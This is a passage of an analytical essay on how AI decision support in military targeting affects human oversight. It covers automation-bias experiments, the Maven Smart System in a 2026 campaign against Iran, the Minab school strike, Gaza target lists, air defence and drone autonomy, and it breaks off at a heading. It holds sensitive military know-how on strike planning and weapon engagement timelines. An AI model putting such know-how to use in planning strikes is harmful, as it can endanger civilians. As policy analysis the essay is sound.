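Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate their argument with a strike-planning scenario in which the evidence is satellite images of concealed vehicles at a site, intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, and residents' social media posts mentioning unusual military movement. A conventional staff could also assess the same site, so its process can be compared with AI decision support.

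In an idealised process staffed by people, an imagery analyst studies the shapes under the netting and might conclude that they are farm machinery, which could end the nomination. Otherwise, a target developer compares the images with the intercepts and the posts, and can question the people who wrote the reports or request another drone flight. As in any deliberate strike, a board, a planner and a commander can then each refuse the target or send it back. The pilot typically never sees the target, as in Ekelhof's F-16 example.

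In the memo's scenario, analysts ask the system to find and prioritise targets in their area. Its AI agents combine the three kinds of evidence and present a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each entry. An analyst selects a target and requests strike options, and the system pairs aircraft or other platforms with munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The system proposes one, notes that the available munition has a larger blast radius and updates its collateral damage estimate. The commander, with a legal adviser, must weigh the risk that the target escapes against the greater danger to civilians.

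The table applies the five conditions to each step.

| Step | Staffed process | Software process |
|---|---|---|
| Read the original intelligence | Effective: the imagery analyst can discard the sighting | No human step |
| Combine the sources | Effective: the developer can question authors or seek new evidence | No human step |
| Select the target | Effective: the board can refuse or postpone | Effective if the analyst has time to open and compare the original sources, otherwise nominal |
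| Choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm | Effective: the planner can change the weapon or return the target | Nominal: the analyst can request other options but has no separate estimate |
| Approve the strike | Effective: the commander can question the staff and refuse | Effective for the target's value to the campaign, nominal for its identity and the civilian estimate |
| Release the weapon | Nominal for identity: the pilot does not see the target | Nominal for the same reason |

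People can effectively intervene at five points in the staffed process, but at no more than two in the software process, and at only one if the analyst relies on the summary. Analysts also decide at the start what the system should look for, which influences every nomination, but they make that choice without reviewing this particular one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software. A staff that learned its target was about to move would also have taken shortcuts, and might not have recalculated the blast radius. The five points in the staffed process also depend on people having separate information, which they did not have in the Belgrade case. The software process most clearly loses the disagreement between specialists. If the imagery analyst thinks the shapes are tractors and the linguist thinks the intercept refers to another village, a person developing the target hears both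 objections, whereas a commander using the software may see only a slightly lower confidence score.

### The narrowing argument and its critics

The case that decision support narrows human choice rests on four premises:

1. The software determines which targets and options a person sees.
2. People decide worse when they see less.
3. A person cannot work out from the output what the software left out or got wrong.
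4. The time that the software saves goes into faster and more numerous strikes, not into better review.

If all four claims are true, a person can keep final approval and still lose most of the earlier points where they could effectively intervene. There is a serious objection to each claim.

Human staffs also decide what a commander sees, and they may offer less than AI tools do. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a general's account of the DASH 2 experiment, in which human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, for subtle reasons such as the wrong sensor for the weather. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports much better results from the next experiment, DASH 3, in which the best tool took under a minute and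 97 per cent of its plans were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. This is the strongest evidence that decision support can widen human choice, but the figures come from the Air Force's own public affairs staff and compare the best tool with typical human performance. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which organisers added by hand, so it was a weak test of the kind of error the general had described.

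Even so, a commander with ten workable plans has more choice than one with three plans, perhaps half of which would fail. The colonel who led the experiment gives the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions, each with different risks and support needs. But these are all ways to attack the same target. The software offers more ways to strike but may leave less choice about whom to strike, or whether to strike at all. The critics of the narrowing argument are right about a system that also presents other targets, the option of waiting and the evidence against attacking.

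Seeing fewer options can also improve decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a wildfire by choosing burning tiles on a map. An AI agent scored each possible action from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Players could choose only actions whose score, after a small random boost, came within a set distance of the best. With a distance of 0.2, for example, an action that scored 0.85 stayed available and one that scored 0.6 usually did not. A distance of 1 left every action open, while a distance of 0 with very little random boost left only the agent's top-scoring action. People who used the system did about 30 per cent better than people who played alone, and over 2 per cent better than the AI agent by itself. The margin over the agent, though small, suggests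 that the players still contributed something.

But the game produced a score every time, so the researchers could search for the amount of narrowing that worked best. A force that strikes the wrong house may not find out for weeks, or ever. Players could also still see the tiles the system had ruled out, which were faded, while a force's operators may never see the items that a filter removed. Narrowing is a reasonable design where results are quick and clear, as in scheduling tanker aircraft, but it is much harder to justify for deciding who is a fighter.

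Software can also keep a better record of its reasons than a staff does. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces that would attach to each recommendation a justification officers can trace to its data sources. A person would have to approve any recommendation that affects weapons. Such a record might have helped in the Belgrade case. The target file didn't warn reviewers how the officer had found the coordinates, so they assumed the coordinates were accurate. A line that read "position estimated from a street address" might have prompted someone to check. But the record would also have cited the database with the embassy's old address, and nothing about that citation would have looked wrong. Reviewers can use a traceable justification to find a weak inference, but it seldom helps them notice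 a missing fact.

The same limit applies to warnings about civilians. A system can check every nominated target against a current no-strike list and flag a nearby hospital that tired planners with old spreadsheets might miss, but only if somebody has added the hospital to the list. Tenet admitted that the American databases existed to catalogue targets, not "non-targets", and that embassies received little attention as a result. Decision support could protect civilians better than a staff does if the force maintains its data on civilian sites as carefully as its data on the enemy and reviewers can consult a source outside the system.

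The most optimistic claim is that AI could take over technical detail and give people more time for higher-level choices, such as compliance with the law of war. Kahn (2025) makes this argument in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, but adds that this is how it would work "in a perfect world". Kahn also notes that human intervention can do harm. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they could. But a catapult launch is nearly the same each time, and the Navy can test it thoroughly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make a similar distinction within air planning. They would automate the allocation of aircraft, which resembles parcel delivery, and leave the choice of weapon to experienced planners.

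Staff can use the time a decision-support tool saves to review plans and explore alternatives, or to respond faster. Early evidence from MASH suggests that they used it to complete more taskings. An air battle manager told the Air Force that one tasking used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time.

The invented review team shows how far a force can raise its output before reviewers have less time for judgment. If 30 of the 36 minutes per nomination went on finding files and copying data, and software now does that work, the team can handle 240 nominations a day and still spend six minutes judging each one. At 100 a day, reviewers could more than double that time, but at 1,000 they would have only 86 seconds per nomination.

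## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Extra review time helps only if reviewers use it to find mistakes. After the DASH 2 experiment, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that a person would have to stay in the loop to make sure every plan was viable, and Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors are harder to catch. Claude did not say how many of the faulty plans people had noticed. Henley reports that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. Without that change, a reviewer would have had to find the 30 per cent that were invalid.

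Researchers have tested reviewers mainly on simpler tasks, by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin present what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the experiment as an online survey for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All the civilians had attended university and were 25 or younger.

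Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten real rounds. In each real round they had 10 or 7 seconds, and some of the aircraft's features were hidden. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the text described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

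The study measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

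The study counts automation bias only when people changed their answer, so its results don't show that cadets caught 92 per cent of the AI's errors. If a cadet mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one and the AI then gave the same wrong answer, the error went through without counting as automation bias. This probably happened fairly often, since even in the untimed practice rounds cadets were right only 77 per cent of the time, and civilians 52 per cent.

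Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting an algorithm's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. The study reports almost no difference between the groups, with aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' easy rounds with AI advice and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. These figures look too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 such rounds, and the study's total is 516. That total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping a correct answer after hearing correct advice isn't algorithm aversion. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. It is therefore unclear whether cadets are less prone than civilians to undue distrust.

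Such distrust can also kill people. The study cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the study, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The researchers suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but they did not test this. Nobody assigned some cadets to AI training and others to none, and people who choose a military academy may already differ from other students. Cadets knew far more about AI than the civilians, yet AI background did not predict who made the error once the analysis controlled for other differences. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore goes beyond the evidence. Horowitz told the outlet that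 the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Other experiments

The civilians came from an earlier and larger survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults and found that people with some knowledge of AI relied on it most. After AI advice, 20 per cent of people with the least AI background changed their answer, compared with 25 per cent of those with a moderate background and 16 per cent of those with the most. The advice was right about half the time, so many of these changes were improvements, and the curve shows reliance rather than error. Horowitz and Kahn also saw no reason to expect military staff to do the task differently from the public. The West Point results are evidence against that assumption and against applying civilian findings directly to soldiers.

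People deferred much more in a simulation of drone strikes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants a rapid series of eight images, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot that had told participants it could make mistakes then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, and 67 per cent of the time in an online one with 423. Accuracy on the trials where the robot disagreed fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

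These rates are not strictly comparable with the cadets' 8.3 per cent, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement and their participants were not soldiers. But civilians in the aircraft task also deferred far less often than Holbrook's participants, so military training can't explain most of the gap. A likelier reason is that people in the aircraft task could compare visible features with a guide, whereas those in the drone task had only a faint memory of what they had seen. In the laboratory, participants who did not defer to the robot had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, against 49 for those who did. For targeting, this suggests that access to the original footage may matter more than a reviewer's general scepticism about AI.

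Senior officers express some scepticism about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in hypothetical AI systems with different features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust was also lower for systems that killed more civilians and higher for those governed by international rules. One respondent wanted strike systems to be more than 95 per cent accurate if no human could be held accountable. However, the survey measured only stated trust, and an officer who reports distrusting AI may still approve its proposals when busy.

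### From the laboratory to combat

In both the aircraft and the drone tasks, the machine was wrong about half the time. No force would knowingly buy such a system, and reviewers may be less alert with a more accurate one. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 medical informatics review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 49 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the fiftieth to be wrong. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate how well reviewers would perform in service.

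Other differences between study participants and officers could make officers more or less likely to catch the machine's errors. Course credit is a weak incentive, and an officer who knows that a family may be in the building might look harder. Holbrook and colleagues saw a hint of this, since participants were less willing to abandon a judgment that a target was civilian than one that it was an enemy. An officer can also consult colleagues and lawyers, but the officer may be exhausted, and a superior may be waiting for the strike.

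The West Point experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. It could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In targeting, for example, a person might fail to look for civilians near a target because the software did not flag any, or fail to ask about footage that a filter had discarded.

Finally, the participants worked alone, but an armed force can teach a whole team to defer to software. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which tracking and identification failures in the Patriot missile system contributed to three deaths. The established practice of favouring the automated settings made the accidents more likely. If procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, an operator who follows them may have no personal bias.

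### Confirmation, offloading and lost skill

Automation bias has at least one direct test in a military sample. The evidence for the related problems is thinner.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Lushenko names it as a risk for military users of AI but does not measure it. In the closest evidence, Holbrook's civilians became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random. An analyst who already suspects a house could react the same way when software ranks it highly, feeling that a second source had confirmed the suspicion even if both judgments came from the same intercepted call.

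In cognitive offloading, a person leaves the reasoning to the machine and stops forming a separate view. The aircraft task could hardly reveal this, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer in *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the rest. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant sacrificing the civilians.

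Thirty cadets changed their judgment about how many civilians to sacrifice, 49 per cent of the robot group and 48 per cent of the human group. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so this is evidence of influence, not of missed errors. There was also no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Even so, it is uncomfortable that so many future officers changed their judgment twice as the advice changed.

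The argument that automation erodes human skill relies mainly on evidence from aviation. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, list skill decay among the risks of autonomous systems and cite a study which found that flight-deck automation eroded airline pilots' fine motor skills. Flying by hand is a physical skill, and we can only infer that the ability to read imagery or judge a source would fade in a similar way.

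A force could also lose these skills without any individual forgetting them. *Tools of war and virtue* argues, in relation to moral skill, that military deskilling is a problem of institutions as well as individuals. The same reasoning applies to analysis. If an army using Maven needs only a small team, it will train far fewer analysts to develop targets without it. After some years, the reviewers may have approved thousands of nominations without ever building one, which would make it hard for them to recognise a badly built one.

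### How missed errors add up

A hypothetical example shows the effect of a falling catch rate. Suppose that software produces 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and human reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors and approve the other 20. The force then increases the volume to 10,000 nominations with the same error rate, so 1,000 are wrong. If the reviewers, now hurried and used to agreeing, catch only 30 per cent of the errors, they approve 700 wrong nominations.

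Missed errors have risen 35-fold, from 20 to 700, because volume has grown tenfold and reviewers now miss 70 per cent of errors instead of 20 per cent. To keep missed errors at 20, reviewers would have to catch 98 per cent of all errors. If they approve every correct nomination, the share of approved targets that are wrong rises from about 2 per cent to about 7 per cent.

Better software can offset weaker review. If only 2 per cent of the 10,000 nominations were wrong, reviewers who caught 30 per cent of the errors would let 140 through, fewer than the 200 that would pass with the original software and the original, attentive reviewers. But the less attentive reviewers would stop only 60 errors, and nearly all the protection would come from the software. Some people conclude from this that human control belongs at the design stage.

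A catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who refuses every nomination catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of how well people work with AI must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. If reviewers in the larger example also refused 5 per cent of the 9,000 correct nominations, the force would lose 450 valid targets. Commanders might then press reviewers to refuse less often, which would let more errors through.

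The 80 and 30 per cent figures are assumptions. None of these experiments measured how many wrong nominations a real targeting staff catches, and a force would find it hard to measure this from operations alone, since it may never learn that a person it killed was a civilian.

### What might help

Training is the most popular remedy. The West Point results are consistent with training helping, but the curve in Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests caution about short courses. A course that took operators from no knowledge of AI to a little might increase their reliance on the software. However, the survey compared different people at one time, so it cannot establish that teaching someone would move them along the curve.

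The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the young civilians changed theirs about as often under either description. The cadets' habit is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets gained nothing by trusting the "extensively tested" one more. In service, an inflated test report or confidence score could mislead careful officers more than careless ones.

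Explanations of the AI's output do not seem to help reviewers catch its errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution* describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Teams that saw explanations were no more accurate than teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, research on automation bias supports designs that make people verify the output independently, and explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

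Designers can encourage verification by making people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation or showing the recommendation only on request. They did not test either measure, but they cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which interventions of this type reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. Participants in the drone simulation also gave an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. An independent first judgment is likely to help more if the reviewer bases it on evidence that remains available afterwards. For example, an analyst could write down what the raw footage shows before seeing the software's label, then keep the footage open for comparison.

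A guaranteed minimum of time would be easier to impose. The American advocacy group ARI proposes giving a human five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, except in urgent defence, because it believes automation bias and haste turn supervision into rubber-stamping. But more time does not guarantee better review. Cadets who had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft mostly resisted wrong advice. Participants in the drone simulation mostly followed a robot's guesses, even though they could study the image for as long as they liked.

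## Which military functions lose the most room for intervention

A logistics officer and an air-defence crew may defer to software for the same psychological reasons, but the crew may have no chance to correct a mistake. The officer can usually turn the trucks around the morning after approving a faulty ammunition plan, while the crew may shoot down an airliner within a minute of accepting a faulty identification.

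### How to compare functions

Five criteria help compare military functions: the time available, the volume of decisions, the reliability of the communications link, reversibility, and how many later steps rely on the output.

The time available to intervene runs from the moment a person first sees a proposal to the last moment when an order could still stop the action. In missile defence, physics sets this interval. When a force plans to bomb fixed buildings, its commanders mostly set the interval themselves, so a shortage of time is usually "induced", in Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini's sense.

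The volume of decisions determines how much of the available time each one gets. The communications link matters when the weapon is far from its operator, because a stop order has to reach it. Reversibility covers undoing a result and halting an action midway. For example, a truck can turn back and a circling drone can return to base, but no one can recall a fired shell.

People at later steps may also rely on an output without checking it against anything else. A wrong label in a target database can pass through the choice of weapon, the estimate of civilian harm and the legal advice, and each may be correct for the building the label describes.

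A function that leaves people little room to intervene may not have lost much of that room to AI. Air-defence crews had only seconds to intervene well before machine learning. Target staffs in 2003 had days and a great many people, so they had far more room for intervention to lose.

### Maven and the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System is the main American software for nominating targets and planning strikes. According to Defense One (2026), Google designed the original Project Maven to help analysts search drone video but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took over the work. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting. A senior official put the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025.

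The corps's best-known result, 20 people doing the work of 2,000, compares staff sizes but not how many wrong targets each group let through. Many of the 2,000 presumably spent their days copying data between systems, and removing them does little harm. But even if nine in ten did only that, the number of people exercising some judgment fell from 200 to 20.

Maven also removes a manual step between approval and firing. Once a person approves a target, the software automatically sends the target data and fire orders to the artillery units. Previously someone had to re-enter this information by hand, which was slow and introduced errors, but it gave one more person a chance to notice mistakes such as coordinates in the wrong town.

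The corps seems to have adopted Maven for its speed rather than its accuracy in recognising objects. Air Force Times cites 2024 data in which Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. By then, Maven had been central to the corps's targeting for two years. The current software is probably more accurate.

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026 and was Maven's largest known test. The public record mixes official statements with anonymous accounts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" and promised that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.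 Cooper's promise concerns who approves a strike, and a force could keep it while giving each approver almost no information on which to base the decision.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, describes how Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance while staff planned the war. Most of the detail comes from more than a dozen unnamed people. The AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards, so an early mistake could have gone undetected in the assessment, as Annett and Giordano feared.

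Press accounts disagree about what Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven, does. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it scans and summarises documents, but Air Force Times reports that Maven uses it to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. If so, the software would do the first part of the legal adviser's job, and the adviser would start from a finished argument for attacking. An adviser with time and the original intelligence could still challenge that argument.

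American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's total averages one target every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. The Israeli military has said that the United States and Israel spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites beforehand. But hundreds of locations were added to the American list only in the last weeks before the war, and the later strikes must have included many targets that nobody had examined at leisure.

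Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* that the new feature of this war is scale. He told O'Connor that operators' time to review target packages is "exceedingly small", and that a design flaw can do outsized damage when software combines so much of the intelligence. Neither Feldstein nor the Pentagon gives a figure for review time.

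### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, many of them children. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Satellite pictures show that the building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. By the time of the strike, it had three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls, and the nearby watchtowers were gone. Verified video shows a Tomahawk missile striking the base next door that day, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

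The cause is less certain because the account of it comes from leaks. People briefed on the preliminary American inquiry told The New York Times in March that the United States was responsible. They said officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data in which the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school a military target. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

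Accounts of AI's role changed during the year. In March, officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. They said Maven mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while this compound had probably been on a list for years. In September, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on the internal inquiry, which blamed old intelligence, late satellite updates and excessive trust in AI. In October, EconoTimes relayed another Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site.

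These accounts are compatible if "recommended" means that Maven highly ranked a building already mislabelled in the database. The software would then have passed on a human mistake, and staff would have trusted the result too much. If Maven had proposed a building that nobody had listed, the error would have started with the software. The evidence favours the first explanation. The Defense Intelligence Agency had coded the building as military, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. But nobody outside the inquiry knows what the reviewers saw on their screens, including whether Maven displayed the age of the data.

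People had several chances to stop the strike. Each entry in the agency's database has an office responsible for keeping it current. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note never reached the people who needed it because the systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Reviewers normally recheck a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, Albergotti writes, and can ask for software that compares new images with old ones. Albergotti could not establish whether anybody asked for it. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

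A rough calculation suggests that there was time for a fresh check. Assuming an analyst needed half an hour to compare the file on one target with recent imagery, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about two eight-hour days for 32 analysts. The intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands, and the United States chose when to start the war. Those analysts had other work, but the school was a fixed target, so nothing about it required anyone to hurry.

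Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but carried it into operational decisions very quickly, with fewer chances to verify it. That is plausible for the campaign as a whole but unproven for this one building, because no published evidence shows how long anyone reviewed the target or how long they would have spent without Maven. The Belgrade embassy bombing followed almost the same course without AI.

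Albergotti draws the opposite lesson, that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because an internet search could have found the school in public sources. Central Command seems to agree, since The Yeshiva World reports that the command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Whether this helps depends on what data the software uses. A program that compares last week's satellite image with one from 2013 gives the reviewer independent information, but one that consults the same target database would have wrongly confirmed that the school was a naval building.

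Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". Lewis also thinks that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

### Target lists in Gaza

A recent photograph could have corrected the file on the compound in Minab. Software that nominates people as targets poses a harder problem, because no photograph shows whether a man is a fighter.

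Yuval Abraham's 2024 account in +972 Magazine describes two Israeli systems. The Gospel proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to officers who spoke to Abraham, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 men at its height, and an internal check of a sample found it right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, roughly 3,700 of the men would not have belonged to an armed group or would have had only a loose connection to one.

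The Israeli military rejects this description. It says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm each time.

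Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites the organization's own documentation of Israel's automated tools in Gaza and specifies that only some of them use AI. That distinction matters less for intervention than for law or public relations. Even without AI, a database that combines several sources about a man determines which names an analyst sees and which facts appear beside them. The main disagreement is about the analyst's review. If the army's account of the review is right, it is an effective point of intervention, but if the officers in Abraham's reporting are right that they had about twenty seconds for each name, the review was largely nominal. The army has not published records that would settle the question.

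In an interview with Responsible Statecraft, the researcher Brianna Rosen urged policymakers to press Israel on how human review works in practice. In the Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, she said that several things about Israel's use of AI in Gaza remained unknown.

Given how many civilians have died, Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* suggests that these systems are less precise than claimed. That may explain some of the deaths, but even a perfectly accurate target list would not have protected the families of the men on it. Abraham's sources described permission to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. People set that limit. The army disputes this account. If it is accurate, a commander could have lowered the limit at any time, and better software would have done little to protect those civilians.

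### Air and missile defence

A sea-skimming missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship about 83 seconds after appearing on its radar 25 kilometres away. The crew has to notice the missile, identify it and launch an interceptor early enough to meet it at a safe distance, so the time for judgment may be half a minute or less. A ballistic missile is much faster, though radar usually detects it from farther away.

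Navies and armies gave up part of the decision to fire decades ago. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the American Patriot and Aegis systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators activated that mode. The main intervention point therefore comes before the attack, when a commander decides whether to permit automatic fire and which areas or altitudes to exclude. Automatic fire is safer on a ship alone in open ocean during a war than at a battery beside an airport.

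New AI probably reduces the room for human intervention in air defense only a little further, and better classification could save lives. The danger is that the system will mistake a friendly or civilian aircraft for a missile. The Patriot accidents of 2003 and the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 show that crews can err both by trusting the automation and by rejecting it. A crew with thirty seconds to decide needs independent information, such as flight schedules and a line to civilian controllers, before the alarm sounds.

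Shortage of time does not justify automation against every threat. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than eight minutes to cover the same 25 kilometres. A crew facing one drone has time to look at it with a camera and call a neighbouring unit before shooting it down. If a hundred arrive together, the crew has about five seconds for each. Buying more guns and training more crews would restore some of that time, but nobody can restore it against the sea-skimming missile.

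### Drones that lose their link

Pilots normally steer the small attack drones common in Ukraine by video from an onboard camera until impact. Jamming can cut the video and the controls in the last stretch, when the drone is flying low and close to enemy transmitters. Developers have responded with terminal guidance, which Horowitz calls "last-mile autonomy", in which software locks on to a vehicle that the pilot has marked.

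A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. During that time the pilot can neither call off the attack nor see a civilian walk up to the target vehicle. The loss is limited because the pilot identified the target moments earlier from a live picture and knew that the link might fail. Artillery crews accept a similar loss with every shell, since nobody can call it back in flight.

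People lose much more room to intervene if the software is allowed to choose another target after it loses sight of the marked vehicle. A drone that can only follow that vehicle should break off or crash in a field, but one that is allowed to pick a substitute could attack something that no person selected. Some proposed rules would forbid a weapon from selecting a new target after it loses contact.

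Armed forces on both sides in Ukraine also avoid the problem by flying some drones on a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot keeps the video feed and the controls until impact. The cable limits range and can snag or break, but because it is an option, jamming alone does not force a military to give up the last point where a human can intervene. A force that chooses autonomy has weighed that point against range, cost and ease of use.

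### Unmanned vessels and swarms

An unmanned boat usually leaves people more time to intervene than a drone does. At 20 knots it needs about 16 minutes to cover ten kilometres, and it can stop and wait, which a drone with a small battery can hardly do. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships in the Black Sea with boats that operators steered by satellite. Designers can program such a boat to turn back if the link fails, or to drift until somebody restores contact.

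Communication is the main problem under water because ordinary radio hardly penetrates the sea. An underwater vehicle has to rise towards the surface or put up an antenna to receive an order. If it patrols at depth for a week with permission to attack, by the end its commander is relying on week-old information about which ships are in the area. It would be safer for the vehicle to report a contact and wait for an answer, but doing so would reveal its presence and might let the target escape.

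A swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, combines the weaknesses of several other functions. If one operator is in charge of 50 drones and each needs approval once every five minutes, the operator receives ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each. Most designers would therefore let the operator approve a task for the whole group, such as attacking the vehicles in a certain field, and the drones would divide the vehicles among themselves.

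The drones also rely on one another's observations. If one mislabels a bus and shares the label, ten others may treat it as confirmed, much as the reviewers in the Belgrade case consulted the same wrong record. Jamming can split the group, so that a recall order reaches only some of the drones. The operator's best chance to intervene is before release, when choosing the area, duration and target type. A swarm that only searches and leaves each attack to a person would lose far less room for intervention.

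### Command planning with language models

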